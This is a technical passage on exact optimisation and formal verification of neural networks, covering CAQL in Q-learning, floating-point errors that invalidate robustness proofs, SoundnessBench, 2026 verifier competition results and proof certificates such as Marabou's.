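The same problem arises when a controller plans ahead with a learned model of the world. Li and colleagues use the optimisation mode of α,β-CROWN to choose a sequence of control actions with the lowest predicted cost. If the learned model wrongly predicts that an unusual manoeuvre has almost no cost, a global search is more likely to find it than gradient descent from an ordinary plan. Limiting the actions to those the model has been tested on reduces the risk but may exclude the best plan.

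### CAQL: exact maximisation inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. In Q-learning, a common method, a network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the system adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The number γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If there are only a few actions, the program can try them all. But a robot that sets the force of several motors has a continuous range of actions, so finding the maximum is an output-maximisation problem in its own right.

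Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019) solve this problem with a MIP in *CAQL: Continuous Action Q-Learning*. The state is fixed, so the only free inputs are the actions, which usually lie in a small box. They compared the MIP with gradient ascent and with the cross-entropy method, which samples actions and repeatedly concentrates on the best ones. When the Q network was expressive enough, the MIP produced better and more reliable behaviour than either approximate search. On standard control tasks, CAQL also outperformed methods that train a separate network to choose actions, often by a wide margin when the permitted actions were tightly restricted.

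Exact maximisation is slow here because the program must compute a new maximum for almost every training example. Ryu and colleagues therefore developed faster approximate versions, which also performed well.

In Q-learning, a weak search can make the robot choose a worse action. It also makes the training target too low, so the network learns to undervalue earlier states. If the robot performs badly, engineers can't easily tell whether Q is wrong or the search missed the best action. With an exact maximum, they know that the robot took the action to which Q gave the highest value.

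But an exact search finds the highest value of Q even when that value is an overestimate. Suppose errors in Q raise the maximum by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Each target includes the error from the next state, so the errors accumulate to 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 9.9. A weak search may partly cancel this error by missing the highest values, so replacing it with an exact search could make the estimates worse. Engineers can detect this by comparing the reward that Q predicts with the reward the system receives.

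## Tests of whether the computed bounds can be trusted

An exact optimiser treats a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds almost every result. The optimiser also rounds its own results and may contain bugs. The maximum it reports can therefore be wrong for the deployed network, or even for the real-number function.

### How a correct proof can fail in deployment

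Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three, and one neuron computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 100), with x₁ from 0 to 100 and x₂ and x₃ from 0 to 0.4.

In exact arithmetic the maximum is 0.8, so a solver can prove that h never exceeds 0.9. When x₁ = 100 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.4, the deployed program's output depends on the order in which it adds:

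| Order | Rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, then x₃ | 100.4 becomes 100, twice | 0 |
| x₂ + x₃, then x₁ | 100.8 becomes 101 | 1 |

The second order breaks the limit even though the proof is correct, because the proof is about a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

Single precision, a common format, keeps about seven digits, so its errors are much smaller, but they still occur. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216. A network may add thousands of terms per neuron, and software libraries and chips group these sums differently to save time.

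Solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. Suppose a MIP solver accepts any value of z within 0.00001 of a whole number, and a neuron has U = 1,000. With z = 0.00001 the neuron counts as inactive, but the constraint h ≤ Uz lets it output 0.01. The solver may then report a maximum that the network never reaches. Running the network on the input the solver found exposes this error. It is more dangerous for the reported maximum to be too low, which can happen if rounding pushes a branch's computed upper bound below the incumbent. The solver may then discard the branch that contains the true maximum, and its output gives no sign of this.

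### Verified networks that misbehave

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether floating-point errors matter in practice. They trained two small image classifiers and used MIPVerify to prove that no small change to an image would alter its label. They dimmed each of 64 images until MIPVerify could only just complete the proof, then searched for a permitted change that made the running network misclassify the image. They repeated the search for five ways of computing the convolutional layers on CPUs and GPUs.

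Jia and Rinard found an input that contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. They had deliberately made the images borderline, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images. Where rounding overturned the correct label, its score had led the next highest by at most 0.00032.

CROWN's looser bounds happened to give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it made no robustness claims about the dimmed images that rounding could make false. However, when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN's proofs wrong too.

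Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also considered malicious designers, and showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a designer can exploit rounding to make a network's actual robustness differ from the robustness an exact verifier computes. Other researchers have since designed networks whose behaviour changes with the computing environment in which they are deployed. A verifier can miss this even if it makes no errors about the full-precision network. These attacks are a greater concern for an engineer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier than for one who trained the network in-house.

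### Allowing for rounding

The simplest precaution is to leave a margin, for example by proving that a network withstands changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone has also proved how large the errors can be. In the three-digit example, a margin of 0.1 between the maximum and the limit was too small.

By a standard result, if a program adds n products in any order, the rounding error in the total is at most about n × u × S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is the largest relative error of one operation. In single precision, u is about 0.00000006, so with 1,000 products and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006, and usually far less. A verifier can widen each neuron's bounds by this amount and carry the wider bounds forward, but the extra width builds up from layer to layer.

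Outward rounding is a related method, in which the verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, adding from left to right turns 100.4 into 101 and then 101.4 into 102, which gives a loose but valid upper bound of 2 on h. Outward rounding always covers the verifier's own rounding, but it covers the deployed program's rounding only if the verifier follows the same operations as the program. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a less precise chip could invalidate a proof.

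Few verifiers guarantee floating-point soundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers promise it on CPUs but entered the tool in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU.

A solver could instead calculate with exact fractions. Jia and Rinard expect this to be slow, and the result would strictly apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. They also suggest restricting the network. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding each sum to the nearest 0.01 removes the error. The verifier and the deployed program then compute the same function. Such networks, called quantised, have been studied less than ordinary ones, and an engineer would have to train one specially.

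### Hiding counterexamples from verifiers

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a programming mistake can make a bound wrong by any amount. Such mistakes are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult verification problems. If one program reports a proof and no other program finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find.

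Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by training networks to have counterexamples at chosen inputs. The training made each network misclassify those inputs by a small margin and resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps, and with a second collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that these attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. They examined the counterexamples in two of the networks, and these were typically less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs. They also added properties without a planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every answer was "violated".

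The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks, which contained average-pooling layers. Such a layer replaces each patch of numbers with its average, and the stride sets how far apart the patches are. Both programs used a package called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the stride always equalled the patch width. When it didn't, the bounds were wrong and the package gave no warning. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both programs wrongly reported that they had proved all nine properties when they split on ReLUs. The package's developers have since fixed the bug.

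Average pooling is linear, so these were ordinary ReLU networks, and rounding did not cause the mistake. Marabou's false proofs were on other kinds of network. Its developers suspected that the way it used an external solver was to blame, but the cause remains unknown.

The other ReLU networks, without pooling or attention, contained 137 of the planted counterexamples, and no program made a false claim about any of them. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the test can't expose a bug when a program gives no answer. The programs had 100 seconds per property and often ran out of time, even on properties without a planted counterexample.

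### When a counterexample counts

To settle disagreements between programs, the competition's organisers require any program that reports a violation to supply an input that demonstrates it, and they run that input through the network themselves. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting inputs that broke the specification by a small amount. This changed the problem, because one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the permitted set, and both answers would count as correct.

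In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They computed the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and refuted any program that had reported a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample avoided a penalty, but the counterexample couldn't refute other programs' proofs.

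The running example has a maximum of 1, so the property that its output stays below 1.00005 is true. If a program submits x = 1 as a counterexample, the output falls 0.00005 short of violating the property, so the program isn't penalised, and neither is one that proved the property.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors. A borderline counterexample may work in ONNX Runtime and fail elsewhere. Using the same software for every check makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but an engineer should still check a counterexample on the deployed system.

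### The 2026 results on problems with known answers

The competition's sat_relu benchmark consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, as in the hardness proofs. Half the formulas have a solution, and the designer knows the correct answer for every network. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. SuperSimple, the baseline without branch and bound, got 65 right and 14 wrong. A valid counterexample here must have inputs of exactly 0 or 1, so some of the 14 wrong answers may have been counterexamples from its PGD attack with inputs close to those values, rather than false proofs.

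SoundnessBench was harder. The 2026 version had 60 properties, and unlike the 2025 version it included some that appear to be true:

| Program | Proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN had the most correct answers, but its one penalty cost 150 points, so Vibecheck won. NeuralSAT's eight penalties left it with −930 points. The published results don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so these penalties needn't all be soundness bugs.

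The same caution applies to the totals for the whole main ranking, which count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together:

| Program | Total | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on sat_relu |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a test of distorted digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on an image-generation test |
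| CORA | 1 | sat_relu |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five programs had none. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so the search itself may have been correct. For someone deciding whether to rely on a proof, a single false "holds" may matter more than Agate's total of 955.

### Scoring by agreement

SobolBox is a useful test of the scoring system because it doesn't attempt proofs. It samples the network's outputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports "holds" if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer says these answers are unsound. In optimisation terms, SobolBox treats the incumbent, the best value found so far, as the upper bound.

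It still scored 84.4% on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 115 "holds" answers, 42 counterexamples and no penalties. It got full marks on two other benchmarks. The organisers counted 204 of its "holds" answers as correct over the whole ranking.

Most of these answers were probably correct. The networks have few inputs, so a thorough search often finds a violation if one exists. But the scoring checks only whether anyone refuted the answer, not whether the program had a proof. On the image-generation benchmark, SobolBox answered all 21 questions, with nine accepted "holds" answers, ten counterexamples and two penalties. No other program proved more than eight of those properties, so SobolBox seems to have earned points for a property that nobody had proved or refuted.

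With 10 points for an accepted answer and a penalty of 150, guessing "holds" gains points on average whenever the chance of refutation is below 1 in 16. Whether guessing succeeds therefore depends on the choice of test problems. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately kept some properties with counterexamples, so answering "holds" to all 200 would have scored −3,280. On the vision transformers, the same strategy would have scored 2,000, which was ACT's score. There is a precedent for doubting ACT's result. Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou reported proofs for every property of the vision-transformer benchmark in 2023, and that these later turned out to be unsound.

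Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence if they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple have all used auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that package can make several programs return the same wrong answer. Judging results against known answers would help, and Ladner and colleagues plan to explore this for future competitions.

### Proof certificates

A program could instead supply evidence that others can check. A counterexample is enough to prove a violation, but a certificate that the property holds has to justify discarding every branch that the search ruled out.

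In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature to Marabou. The certificate is a tree that mirrors the search, with a list of multipliers for each discarded branch. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

Here is a certificate that the running example, f(x) = h₁ − 2h₂, never reaches 1.2. The tree has one split, on the first ReLU.

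- If the first ReLU is active, h₁ = x. Adding h₂ ≥ x − 1 and h₂ ≥ 0, with multipliers 1 and 1, gives 2h₂ ≥ x − 1. The output x − 2h₂ is therefore at most 1.
- If the first ReLU is inactive, h₁ = 0. Multiplying h₂ ≥ 0 by 2 shows that the output −2h₂ is at most 0.

Both results contradict an output of 1.2. A checker only has to confirm that the two branches cover both states of the ReLU and that the multiplication and addition are right. It doesn't need a record of how Marabou found the multipliers or chose the split.

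Some of a solver's deductions go beyond simple sums. For example, if Marabou has shown that a neuron's weighted sum is at most 0, it can conclude that its ReLU output is 0. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that certificates record each such step as a lemma, with multipliers that justify the bound it starts from.

When Isac and colleagues ran their checker on Marabou's proofs, it rejected only 77 branches, probably because of numerical instability. Without the certificates, nobody would have known which branches to doubt. But the certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before Marabou starts recording the proof. If the preprocessing makes a mistake, the result could be a valid proof of the wrong statement.

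### Who checks the checker

With a certificate, one has to trust the checker instead of the solver, and the checker is much smaller. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could in principle make it accept a wrong proof.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement proof checker that calculates with unlimited precision. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and has several modes that trade reliability for speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a proof, made with that theorem prover, that when the checker finds a contradiction, the original verification problem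 has no solution.

The main obstacle is the computing resources the proofs require. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the proofs take up a lot of memory, and that Marabou must switch off some of its time-saving features because the proof format doesn't support them. They propose using CORA to simplify the network and Marabou to prove the property on the simplified version where possible, which should make the certificates smaller.

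The fastest verifiers would produce even larger certificates. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 subproblems per property on one image classifier, and roughly half the subproblems in a tree of two-way splits are final branches. If each final branch needed 1,000 multipliers of four bytes, the certificate for one property would be about a gigabyte. In principle, the α and β values that β-CROWN already computes could serve as the multipliers. A checker would then recompute each branch's bound once, with safe rounding, without repeating the search for good values.

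Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, also address this problem in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025). Ladner and colleagues cite the growth of such research and say that requiring proofs for "holds" answers is a long-term goal of the competition.

### Certifying a maximum

Most of this carries over to optimisation. A certificate for a maximum consists of an input that reaches the reported value and a tree proving that no input gives a higher one. In the running example, the input is x = 1 and the tree is the one above, since its branches prove upper bounds of 1 and 0. A certificate for a minimum perturbation would combine a bad input at distance d with a proof that no bad input is closer.

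An engineer can do this without a special proof-producing optimiser. Any fast program can compute a candidate maximum, and Marabou can then try to prove that no output exceeds it by more than, say, 0.0001. If it succeeds, bugs in the first program don't matter. The proof may be slow because the threshold is close to the true maximum, as in the last steps of bisection, and recording the proof takes extra computation.

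Errors are also easier to detect in optimisers than in verifiers. Suppose a bug makes both compute an upper bound of 0.9 for the running example. A verifier checking whether the output stays below 2 would still return the correct answer, so no counterexample could expose the bug. An optimiser would report the 0.9, and any input with a higher output, such as x = 0.95, would refute it. If two optimisers return intervals that don't overlap, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true maximum. Developers can also test the bounds inside the network by running sample inputs and checking that every weighted sum lies between its L and U. ACT includes such a check but still received ten penalties, so passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are correct.

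Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic applies to the network computed with real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds. To cover that program, the engineer has to add a proved limit E on its rounding error to the certified maximum p, which gives a limit of p + E. Knowing p lets the engineer work out how large E can be, which a verifier's yes-or-no answer does not. If a steering command must stay below 10 degrees and the certified maximum is 9.2, any E below 0.8 is small enough.
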